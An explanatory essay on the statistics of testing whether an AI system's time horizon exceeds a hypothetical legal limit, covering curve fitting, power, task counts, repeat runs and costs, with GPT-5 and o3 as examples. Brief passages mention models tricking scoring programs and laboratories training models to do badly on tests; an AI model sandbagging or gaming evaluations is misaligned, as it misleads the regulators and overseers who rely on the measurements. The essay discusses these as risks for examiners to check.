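# How many tasks, repeat runs and dollars it takes to tell whether an AI system's time horizon is above or below a legal limit

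## What has to be decided, and how a time horizon is measured

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a three-hour time horizon succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person three hours. It does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They wanted a single scale that covered both very weak and very strong AI systems, in units people could understand.

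Suppose a law treated AI systems differently once their time horizon reached 16 hours. Before releasing a new model, a laboratory submits it to an examiner, who must rule whether its horizon is below the limit. The examiner can only estimate the horizon, by giving the model tasks and counting its successes. The estimate will have some chance error, so some rulings will be wrong. How often that happens depends on how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

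### The legal position

As of early December 2026, no law or bill appears to limit an AI system's time horizon, so the 16-hour limit is hypothetical. The closest proposals use other measures. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks laboratories to give a quarter of their computing power to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories adopt voluntary "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements.

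Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. One reason a legislator might prefer a time horizon is that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A time horizon is a property of the finished system, including its tools.

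*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and set up a federal agency to enforce the ban. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass. If it did, the agency would still have to turn that standard into something an examiner could measure. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows how plans to control the speed of AI development would work in practice, and that unless someone develops the mechanisms now, policymakers will later adopt flawed ones.

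### From tasks to passes and failures

METR's procedure is the natural one for a law to borrow. Its current version starts with 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are grouped into 79 task families, each with one to 20 similar tasks. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model has to identify which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, it has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules it must infer from examples. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it has to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

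METR then measures how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by two statisticians, reports that a task typically has about four of these human baselines. METR sets aside the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and uses an expert's figure instead.

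To test an AI system, METR's staff first connect it to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and passes the results back, because a bare language model can't open files or run commands. They adjust this set-up on a small separate group of tasks to remove failures that have nothing to do with ability. They then make the runs that count towards the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the current number as six independent runs per task; Kwa and colleagues made about eight. Each run is recorded as a pass or a fail. If a task is scored on a sliding scale, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance.

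Reviewers then check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program, and correct the results. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. An examiner acting under a law would also need to check for results that are too low, since a laboratory that wants clearance benefits from a short measured time horizon. The laboratory could get one by using a poor scaffold or by training the model to do badly on tests.

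### Reading the horizon off a curve

What comes out is a long table of passes and failures on tasks of known length. To get a single number from it, METR fits a curve to the success rate. METR (2026), in a March note on modelling assumptions, gives the formula:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task in human time and p is the chance that the system passes it. The two unknowns are h, the time horizon, and β, the slope, which says how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to think about in terms of odds, the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing:

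p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

When the task is as long as the horizon, h/t is 1, so the odds are even and p is 50% whatever the slope β. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds by 2^β.

A computer searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four stand-alone tasks. Otherwise a few large families could dominate the result.

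Suppose a system passes 72% of its runs on one-hour tasks and 30% on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of passing are 72/28, or 2.57, at one hour and 30/70, or 0.43, at eight. The odds fall by a factor of six over three doublings of task length, so each doubling divides them by the cube root of six, about 1.82. The slope is therefore β = ln 6 / ln 8 = 0.86. The horizon is the task length at which the odds fall to 1, a 50% pass rate, and solving h^0.86 = 2.57 gives h = 3.0 hours. A real fit uses tasks of many lengths, but the horizon is still the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

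The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the shorter length at which the system succeeds four times in five. Odds of four to one put it at h × (1/4)^(1/β), which in the example is 36 minutes, a fifth of the time horizon. Real systems look much like this. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope on the original tasks at roughly 0.6, apparently counted per doubling of task length, which comes to about 0.87 in natural logarithms. (Slopes from different publications need this conversion before anyone compares them.)

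A slope of 0.86 is shallow, which causes much of the examiner's difficulty. On three-hour tasks, the three-hour system succeeds 50% of the time, and a system with a horizon of an hour and a half succeeds 35% of the time. A twofold difference in horizon therefore changes the success rate by only 15 percentage points, and when there are few tasks, chance alone can create or hide a gap of that size.

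### Putting an interval around it

METR expresses the chance error as a 95% confidence interval, which it gets by resampling its own data. It draws task families at random from the 79, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task, in the same way. Then it fits the curve again and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval.

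The draws start with families because a system that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. A program that redrew only the runs would count a dozen near-copies of a task as a dozen separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would be far too narrow. Drawing families first shows how different the measured time horizon might have been with another set of tasks of the same kind, which is what an examiner wants to know.

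METR (2026) reported a time horizon of 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3, with an interval from 74 to 201 minutes, in the January release of the current task suite. If the legal limit had been two hours, o3's estimate would have been over it by one minute. But the data are about as compatible with a horizon of 74 minutes as with one of 201, so an examiner could not tell from the estimate alone whether o3 was over the limit. The examiner would also need a rule for how to use the whole interval.

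### What the number does not mean

The hours in an AI system's time horizon refer to how long a task takes a human who does it for comparison. Thomas Kwa, in a January 2026 note for METR, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. People often take it to be the length of time for which a system can work alone, but METR says on its results page that this is wrong. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in a few hours.

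An examiner learns little about a model's time horizon by letting it run for 16 hours and checking whether it is still working. A laboratory also can't get under the legal limit by ending sessions at 15 hours if the model takes three hours to finish tasks that take a person 20. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share the problems. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of what came before.

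A horizon of 16 hours describes a system's performance on a particular distribution of tasks, and the same system has a different horizon on a different distribution. Nguyen and Fithian formally define the horizon by measuring a task's length as the time a human needs to complete it. The horizon is the length at which the system's average success rate, on tasks of that length within the distribution, equals one half. The difference between distributions can be huge, with Kwa's note for METR putting horizons on visual computer-use tasks at 40 to 100 times lower than those on software tasks.

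A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to their own organisation's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At those ratios, a repair that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer about one to three hours. A statutory limit of "16 hours" would therefore be undefined unless the statute also named the kind of task and the kind of person, or referred to a test that fixes both.

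### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the statute has done that. The system then has a definite true horizon, but the examiner doesn't know it and can make two mistakes. A false clearance is a ruling that the system is below the limit when it is at or above it, which gives the public a system the law meant to hold back. A false restriction is a ruling that the system is above the limit when it is below it, which stops a laboratory from using a system it was entitled to use.

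The examiner can always make one mistake less common by making the other more common. An examiner who clears a system only when its estimated time horizon is far below the limit will prevent most false clearances, but will also restrict many systems that are in fact below the limit. To reduce both mistakes at once, the examiner needs a more precise estimate.

The usual measure of precision is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For time horizons, it makes sense to state it on the logarithm of the horizon, because an estimate is about as likely to be too high by a factor of 1.3 as too low by the same factor. A 95% interval spans about 3.9 standard errors. For o3, the interval runs from 74 to 201 minutes, and ln(201/74) is 1.0, so the standard error is about 0.25. This means the estimate is typically off by a factor of about 1.3.

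Power is the chance that a test reaches the right ruling when the true horizon lies a stated ratio from the limit. The ratio to the limit is the larger of the true horizon and the limit divided by the smaller, so with a limit of 16 hours, a system at 8 hours and a system at 32 hours both have a ratio of 2. Any statement of a test's power has to include this ratio, because the same test may have 95% power for a system at a quarter of the limit and hardly any for a system at nine tenths of it.

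### Two meanings of "within a factor of two"

A promise that a test can "resolve a time horizon to within a factor of two of the limit" could mean two different things, and meeting one costs more than twice as much as meeting the other.

A strict test might, for example, give the examiner a 5% chance of clearing a system exactly at the limit and an 80% chance of clearing one at half the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve on a natural logarithmic scale, the standard error can then be at most 0.28. With a 16-hour limit and that standard error, the examiner clears a system only if its estimated time horizon is below about 10 hours.

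In the loose sense, the test wrongly restricts a system at half the limit no more than 5% of the time and wrongly clears one at twice the limit no more than 5% of the time. It does not cap the error rate for systems in between. With the cutoff at 16 hours, a standard error of 0.42 is enough to meet both caps.

| True horizon (limit: 16 hours) | Chance of clearance, strict sense | Chance of clearance, loose sense |
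|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 80% | 95% |
| 12 hours | 27% | 75% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 50% |
| 20 hours | under 1% | 30% |
| 32 hours | practically zero | 5% |

In the loose sense, a system exactly at the 16-hour limit has a 50% chance of being cleared, and a 20-hour system, which is a quarter over the limit, has a 30% chance. That may be tolerable if the legislators picked 16 hours as a round number and don't much mind a 20-hour system getting through. If they believe that something dangerous begins at 16 hours, they probably couldn't accept it.

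Protection at the limit has drawbacks, mostly for laboratories. A model with a true horizon of 12 hours is well within the legal limit, yet the examiner restricts it 73% of the time. The strict sense also requires about 2.3 times as much independent evidence, because the evidence required grows with the inverse square of the standard error.

The ambiguity already matters for existing measurements. According to Kwa's note for METR, METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. A 95% interval of that width corresponds to a standard error of 0.35, which meets the promised resolution in the loose sense but not in the strict one. An examiner who kept the chance of wrongly clearing a system at the limit to 5% would clear a system at half the limit only 62% of the time.

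## GPT-5 and a three-hour limit: how the number of tasks grows near the limit

METR has published two time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5. The estimate from its first task suite, which had 170 tasks, was 138 minutes, with a 95% interval from 68 to 281. The January 2026 estimate, from the current suite of 228 tasks, was 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. GPT-5 would have been 42 minutes under a three-hour legal limit by the first estimate and 34 minutes over it by the second, but both intervals contain the limit.

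GPT-5 had not changed between the two estimates, but METR had changed the tasks, partly to include more long ones. METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the new suite and to random noise in the runs. An examiner would want to know how easily bad luck with the tasks can flip a result like this, and how many tasks it would take to prevent that.

### How far each estimate is from three hours

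On the logarithmic scale, the first interval is ln(281/68) = 1.42 wide and the second is ln(480/117) = 1.41. Dividing by 3.9, as for o3, gives a standard error of about 0.36 for both. (The second interval stretches further up than down, so 0.36 is an average of roughly 0.31 below the estimate and 0.41 above it.)

The first estimate, 138 minutes, is below the 180-minute limit by a factor of 1.30. The natural logarithm of that factor is 0.27, or about 0.7 standard errors. The second estimate, 214 minutes, is above the limit by a factor of 1.19, or about half a standard error. Gaps of this size are not unusual. If GPT-5's true horizon were exactly three hours, a test with this precision would give 138 minutes or less about 23% of the time, and 214 minutes or more about 32% of the time.

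An examiner who clears every system with an estimate under three hours would have cleared GPT-5 on the first suite and restricted it on the second. An examiner who accepts at most a 5% chance of clearing a system whose true horizon is exactly three hours would require an estimate below about 100 minutes, and so would have restricted GPT-5 both times. The stricter rule is consistent here mostly because it restricts nearly every system in this range. Even if GPT-5's true horizon were 138 minutes, 42 minutes under the limit, this examiner would restrict it 82% of the time.

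Reanalysing the data doesn't settle whether GPT-5 is above or below the limit. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's public results with slightly different choices about which runs to keep, and got 121 minutes on the first suite and 241 on the second, again on opposite sides of three hours. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the curves slightly too shallow, and the fix lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 16% cut would bring 214 minutes down to the limit.

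METR's intervals also treat each task's human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and got intervals 14% wider. If GPT-5's interval widened by the same proportion, the standard error would be about 0.41.

### What one attempt is worth

The number of tasks a better test needs can be calculated from the logistic curve. Suppose the system has probability p of passing a task on one attempt. The attempt helps the examiner estimate the time horizon h only if p depends on h. On the logistic curve, a small increase in ln h raises p by βp(1 − p) times that increase, where β is the slope.

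Chance works against the examiner, because one attempt gives only a pass or a fail. The variance of that result (the square of its typical chance error) is p(1 − p). Statisticians measure the information in an attempt by squaring the response and dividing by the variance:

information = (βp(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = β²p(1 − p)

Information from independent attempts adds up, and the standard error of ln h is one over the square root of the total. An attempt is most informative when p is ½, where p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of ¼. The most informative tasks are therefore those as long as the system's time horizon, which it passes half the time. If the system attempts n such tasks once each, the standard error is 2/(β√n).

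If a system almost always passes a task, the examiner learns little from another pass. For a system with a three-hour horizon and a slope of 0.86, a one-minute task provides about 4% as much information as a three-hour task, a 20-minute task provides 46%, and a 90-minute or six-hour task provides 92%. The tasks therefore don't all need to be exactly three hours long, but most of them have to be fairly close to that length.

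About 42 independent tasks at the horizon would give a standard error of 0.36, if each had one run and the slope were 0.86. METR needed 170 tasks, and later 228, to reach that precision for GPT-5, with several runs of each. One reason for the larger number is that the suite has to measure weak models as well as strong ones. By METR's count, 66 of the current 228 tasks come from a set of very short ones, which are nearly useless for deciding whether a system's horizon is over three hours. Another reason is that tasks in the same family partly repeat each other.

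### From information to a number of tasks

The examiner knows the limit but not the system's horizon, so the natural test uses tasks as long as the limit. A system whose horizon is near the limit passes about half of them, so each attempt gives close to the maximum information when the ruling is hardest.

It is hard to tell whether a system is below the limit because the pass rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. With a slope (β) of 0.86, a system with a 90-minute time horizon still passes 35.5% of three-hour tasks, compared with 50% for a system exactly at the limit. The examiner has to tell these two rates apart using tasks that are each three hours long.

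To calculate the sample size, first suppose that the examiner will accept a 5% chance of clearing a system whose time horizon is exactly at the limit. On a bell curve, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the middle, so the cutoff for clearance must be z₁ = 1.645 standard errors below the limit.

Suppose also that the examiner wants an 80% chance of clearing a system whose true horizon is below the limit by a ratio r. That system's horizon has to be a further 0.842 standard errors below the cutoff, because 80% of results fall less than 0.842 standard errors above the middle. Call this number z₂. Both distances have to fit into the gap between the system and the limit, which is ln r on the logarithmic scale:

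ln r = (z₁ + z₂) × 2/(β√n)

Solving for the number of tasks gives

n = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (β²(ln r)²)

where

- n is the number of independent tasks, each attempted once;
- z₁ sets the chance of a false clearance at the limit (1.645 for 5%);
- z₂ sets the power (0.842 for 80%);
- β is the slope, in natural logarithms;
- r is the ratio to the limit.

For a ratio of 2 and a slope of 0.86, the numerator is 4 × 2.487² = 24.7 and the denominator is 0.86² × 0.693² = 0.355, so the test needs about 70 tasks.

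The same answer comes out of a more general formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the number of questions needed to detect a given difference between two models' average scores. Near the limit, a gap of ln r in the horizon is a gap of about β(ln r)/4 in the success rate. If a fixed 50% pass rate replaces Miller's second model, and the test only has to guard against error in one direction, Miller's formula reduces to this one. (Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides software for the two-model version.)

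The task counts in the table are original calculations from the formula, not METR's or Miller's figures. They are for a test with a 5% chance of clearing a system whose time horizon is exactly at the limit, 80% power, and one run on each of n independent tasks, each the same length as the limit.

| Ratio to the limit | True horizon, if the limit is three hours | Success rate on three-hour tasks (β = 0.86) | Tasks needed (β = 0.86) | Tasks needed (β = 0.6) |
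|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 minutes | 35.5% | about 70 | about 143 |
| 1.5 | 120 minutes | 41% | about 200 | about 418 |
| 1.25 | 144 minutes | 45% | about 670 | about 1,380 |
| 1.1 | 164 minutes | 48% | about 3,700 | about 7,560 |

The formula uses a bell curve and assumes each task is as informative as it would be at a 50% pass rate, even for systems that pass less often, but neither simplification matters much here. With 71 three-hour tasks, for example, the examiner could clear a system only if it passes 28 or fewer. By an exact count of the possible outcomes, this rule clears a system at the limit just under 5% of the time and one with a 90-minute time horizon 79% of the time.

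### The price of being close

The number of tasks needed is proportional to the inverse square of ln r, so halving the logarithmic distance to the limit quadruples it. A test that needs 70 tasks at a ratio of 2 needs about 280 at a ratio of 1.41, which is half as far from the limit on the logarithmic scale.

Each doubling of the number of tasks lowers the smallest detectable difference by less. With a slope of 0.86, 100 independent tasks are enough to tell whether a system is above or below the limit if its time horizon differs from the limit by a factor of 1.78. With 200 tasks, a factor of 1.51 is enough. Going from 400 tasks to 800 only lowers the factor from 1.34 to 1.23.

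Lowering the error rate adds far fewer tasks than testing closer to the limit. At a ratio of 2, cutting the chance of a false clearance from 5% to 1%, with the power still at 80%, raises the requirement from 70 tasks to 113. A legislator can therefore give the public a good deal more protection with 60% more testing, whereas making the test work at 1.1 times the limit instead of 2 requires more than 50 times as many tasks.

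If GPT-5's true horizon were 138 minutes, as first estimated, the examiner would need about 470 independent three-hour tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that it was under the limit. If the true horizon were 214 minutes, the examiner would need about 1,100 to show, with equivalent error rates, that it was over the limit.

Sample sizes like these are not unusual for AI evaluations. In Miller's worked example, detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 969 independent questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. On three-hour tasks, a three-point difference from 50% corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15, for which the formula gives about 1,700 tasks. This number is higher because single pass/fail results vary more than the continuous scores in Miller's example. A thousand short questions are often fairly easy to write, but a thousand three-hour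 tasks would be more than four times as many tasks as METR has in its entire suite, and most of those tasks are shorter.

### Tasks that are not independent

The formula applies to independent tasks, but a system's results on tasks in the same family tend to be correlated. Miller shows that this can have a large effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, DROP would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision calculated by treating its questions as independent.

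If each task family in a planned test has m tasks, and results within a family have a correlation of c, the required number of tasks rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)c. With three tasks per family and a correlation of 0.5, the number doubles from 70 to 140, in 47 families. Writing one task per family avoids this increase, but the examiner then has to think of 70 different problems.

Repeating a task can't replace adding a new one, because repeat runs of the same task tend to give the same result. The formula therefore counts tasks and assumes one run of each.

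### The slope is a guess

The examiner must choose the number of tasks before seeing the system's results, and so has to guess its slope. The guess matters because the formula squares β, as it does ln r. Zhao's refit gives GPT-5 a slope of 1.11 on METR's first suite and 0.79 on the current one. At a ratio of 2, the examiner would need 42 tasks with the first slope and 82 with the second. Both slopes are for the same model, so the slope evidently depends on the tasks as well as on the system.

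For a high limit, it may be safer to plan with the slope of 0.6. Among the ten strongest models on the current suite in Zhao's refit, the three with the longest horizons also have the three shallowest slopes, from 0.61 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.69. A test made up only of long tasks might not produce such shallow slopes. METR points out that AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and that these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. The curve could therefore be steeper near the horizon than the overall fit suggests, in which case fewer tasks would be enough.

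Guessing the slope wrong does not increase the risk to the public, because a system exactly at the limit passes half of the limit-length tasks whatever its slope, and its chance of being cleared stays at 5%. But overestimating the slope makes it harder for a laboratory to get a system below the limit cleared. If the examiner plans for a slope of 0.86 and uses 70 tasks, but the true slope is 0.6, a system at half the limit passes about 40% of the tasks instead of 35.5%, and its chance of being cleared drops from 80% to just over half.

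### The cheaper promise

All of these counts are for the strict sense of resolving a horizon to within a factor of two. The loose sense puts the cutoff at the limit and allows a 5% error rate for systems with horizons of half or twice the limit, so those systems have to be only 1.645 standard errors from the cutoff. Replacing z₁ + z₂ with 1.645 in the formula gives about 30 tasks for a slope of 0.86 and about 63 for a slope of 0.6.

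The examiner gives the system 31 three-hour tasks and clears it if it passes 15 or fewer. A system with a 90-minute time horizon is refused clearance about 5% of the time, and one with a six-hour horizon is cleared about 5% of the time.

For GPT-5, however, the loose test would have been little use. Both of METR's estimates are within a factor of 1.31 of the three-hour limit, well inside the range where the test gives no guarantee. Keeping error rates at 5% in each direction at a ratio of 1.25 instead of 2 raises the number of tasks needed from 30 to about 290, so the loose test has the same inverse-square growth.

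### A system exactly at the limit

As the ratio approaches 1, ln r approaches zero and the number of tasks needed grows without bound. At a ratio of 1.01, with a slope of 0.86, the strict test needs about 338,000 tasks because it has to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 49.8%. At a ratio of exactly 1, there is no difference to detect and the formula is undefined.

A system exactly at the limit counts as over it, and the strict test restricts such a system 95% of the time. It restricts a system one second under the limit just as often, because the two have practically the same success rate on every task. With any finite number of tasks, the test treats the two systems alike, although the law restricts only the first. Moving the cutoff to favour one system hurts the other by the same amount. In the loose test, each has a 50% chance of being restricted, whether the examiner uses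 31 tasks or 31,000.

Adding tasks narrows the range of horizons in which a system below the limit has less than an 80% chance of being cleared. With 70 tasks, that range runs from 90 minutes to three hours. With 3,700, it covers only the last 16 minutes before the limit. An examiner could also keep adding tasks until the result is clear, which saves money on systems far from the limit, but for a system exactly at the limit the result might never become clear. A statute therefore has to say whether to clear a system when the results are inconclusive. If the examiner must be confident that a system is below the limit before clearing it, laboratories effectively face a lower limit than the one in the statute, and how much lower depends on the number of tasks.

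How often an examiner would face a system this close to the limit depends partly on when laboratories release their models. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizons of the best models released since 2024 had doubled every 89 days. At that rate, the best available horizon takes 89 days to grow from half the limit to the limit, and only about the last 12 of those days are spent within a ratio of 1.1. If laboratories released models without regard to the law, few of the leading ones would fall in that range. But a laboratory that wants to sell the strongest model the law allows has a reason to aim just under the limit, where testing costs the most.

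## GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours: what repeat runs add

A ruling on GPT-5 might require about 470 three-hour tasks, which would be expensive to write and time. Running an existing task again is usually much cheaper, so one way to save money is to write fewer tasks and run each one several times, as METR already does. How much this helps depends on how often a system gets a different result when it repeats a task.

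On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 mostly gets the same result each time it repeats a task. METR found that it passed every run on about a third of these tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second run of a task therefore usually adds little to what the examiner learned from the first.

### How alike repeat runs are

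The within-task correlation, ρ, is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if every run of a task gives the same result.

To calculate ρ for GPT-5, suppose that each task has its own pass probability: 1 for the third that GPT-5 always passes, 0 for the third it always fails, and ½ for the mixed third, which are then coin flips. GPT-5 passes half of its runs overall, so the variance of a single result is ½ × ½ = 0.25. Some of that variance comes from differences between tasks. On two thirds of the tasks, the pass probability is ½ away from the average, and on the rest it equals the average, so the variance between tasks is ⅔ × (½)² = 0.167. The correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks:

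ρ = 0.167 / 0.25 = 0.67

The mixed tasks are probably not all exact coin flips. If their pass probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ would be 0.78. But GPT-5 may have passed some tasks in all six runs partly by luck, since a task with a 90% pass probability has a 53% chance of six passes. A smooth curve of pass probabilities (a beta distribution) allows for both effects. With that curve, two thirds of the tasks have the same result in all six runs when ρ is about 0.70, so 0.67 is a reasonable working value.

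Task length explains very little of the difference between the tasks GPT-5 always passes and those it always fails, and the system can always pass one task but always fail another that takes people equally long. With a horizon of 138 minutes and a slope of 0.86, its pass rate should fall only from 59% on 90-minute tasks to 44% on three-hour tasks.

Experiments on other tests give similar correlations. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times with each of two prompts. The median correlation was 0.74, and about 80% of the problems gave five passes or five failures. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was fairly low, and this probably made the runs more alike.

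In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 attempt each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, 64 times. The correlation was 0.77 on the easiest level, 0.75 on the middle one and 0.63 on the hardest. It was 0.30 for the older GPT-4o, which got only 6.6% of the hardest questions right. An examiner therefore can't assume that a value measured on one system holds for another.

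Nguyen and Fithian also estimate a correlation between runs, but theirs excludes the effect of task difficulty. Their statistical model uses the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks is. It then predicts a system's probability of passing a task from the task's difficulty and the system's general ability. In the model, the system's actual probability is a random draw from a beta distribution around that prediction, and all of its runs on the task share the draw. The correlation measures how widely the draws scatter, so it is high if systems are often unexpectedly strong or weak on particular tasks.

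They added this correlation because repeat runs agree more often than task length alone would predict. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been unanimous, but 83% were. These figures cover all the tasks, including many that were far too easy or too hard for the system. The paper doesn't report the fitted correlation, but it should be lower than the 0.67 for GPT-5, which also includes the agreement that arises because some tasks are hard for every system. An examiner who draws new tasks doesn't know which ones are hard, so 0.67 is the right value for planning. The lower value would apply only if other models' results had already shown how hard each task was.

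### What the extra runs buy

If the system makes m runs of each task and the examiner averages them, the variance per task is

0.25 · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Extra runs shrink only the second term, because the first comes from the choice of tasks. The number of tasks a test needs is proportional to the total variance. With one run per task, the strict test at a ratio of 2 needs 70 tasks. When ρ is 0.67, extra runs reduce that number as follows.

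| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | about 58 | 116 |
| 3 | about 54 | 162 |
| 4 | about 53 | 212 |
| 6 | about 51 | 306 |
| 10 | about 49 | 490 |
| endless | about 47 | endless |

Running each task six times instead of once reduces the number of tasks needed by 19, and unlimited runs would reduce it by only four more. The second run alone gives about half of the possible reduction. If GPT-5's true horizon is 138 minutes, six runs per task reduce the number needed from about 470 to 340, and no number of runs could bring it below about 310.

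Repeat runs help less here than in a worked example by Miller, in which pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because fewer of GPT-5's tasks have a pass probability near 0.5. Six runs cut the variance by 28% for GPT-5, compared with 56% in Miller's example. No number of repeats could cut it by more than 33% for GPT-5 or 67% in Miller's example.

If the examiner has only 55 suitable tasks, three runs of each are enough to replace the 70-task test. With 50 tasks it takes seven runs of each, with 48 it takes 18, and with 47 it takes 70. With 46 tasks, no number of runs is enough. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) describes the same kind of minimum in medical trials that assign whole schools or villages to a treatment. Below a certain number of schools, a trial can't reach the desired power no matter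 how many pupils it measures.

In one of their examples, however, the assumed correlation between pupils at the same school is only 0.05. Repeated measurement can make each school or task worth at most 1/ρ single measurements, where ρ is the correlation between measurements within the same school or task. This limit is 20 for such a school but only 1.5 for a GPT-5 task.

Repeat runs of the same task are not fully independent evidence. Twelve tasks with six runs each produce 72 results, but these give only about as much information as 17 tasks with one run each, which is too little for the 70-task test. If the examiner set the cutoff as though all 72 results were independent, the chance of clearing a system exactly at the limit would be about 21% instead of 5%.

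Zhou and colleagues found that, on their programming problems, pooling all the runs in this way made intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in their ranking of models were too close to tell apart. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error formula that pools runs in the same way, although another formula in their paper correctly separates tasks from runs.

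### How many runs to pay for

The cheapest design depends on what it costs to add a task compared with what it costs to run one. If adding a task costs C and a run costs c, a test with n tasks costs n(C + mc). More runs per task raise the part in brackets but lower n. The total is lowest at

m = √((C/c) · (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula. With ρ at 0.67, its last factor is ½, so the best number of runs is the square root of half the price ratio.

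Suppose, for illustration, that a new three-hour task costs $5,000 to write and time, and each run costs $50. The ratio is 100, so the best number of runs per task, m, is √50, or about seven. Fifty tasks with seven runs each cost $267,500, while 70 tasks with one run each cost $353,500, so repeats save about a quarter of the budget. The number of runs doesn't have to be exactly seven, since 53 tasks with four runs each cost about $276,000, only 3% more than the best design.

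Now suppose the tasks already exist and adding one to the test costs only $25 in staff time. The formula gives m = 0.5, so the examiner should run each task once, the minimum. Seventy tasks then cost $5,250, while 51 tasks with six runs each would cost about $16,600 for the same precision.

An existing task can still be expensive to use if each test risks leaking it. If a $5,000 task has to be replaced after ten tests, each use costs $500, and about two runs per task is best. With this correlation, a second run is worth paying for when adding a task costs more than four runs.

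It is reasonable for METR to run each of its existing tasks six times, because it uses its whole suite for every evaluation and has no unused tasks to add. Once an examiner has run every suitable task, repeating them is the only way to reduce the chance error with more computing power.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on a small pilot study. The plan was to spend the budget on new questions first, then on reworded prompts once the questions ran out. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

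The examiner should still repeat some of the tasks, because ρ can't be estimated from single runs. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems were enough to predict the correlation on the other half to within about 0.1. That is accurate enough for choosing the number of runs, but not for planning a test right at the floor, because the floor would rise from 47 tasks to 54 if ρ were 0.77 instead of 0.67.

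*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that averaging repeat runs can greatly increase a test's power. Wang distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. When two models take the same test, much of the data noise cancels, because both tend to find the same questions hard. Prediction noise does not cancel, and in most of Wang's comparisons it was the larger of the two.

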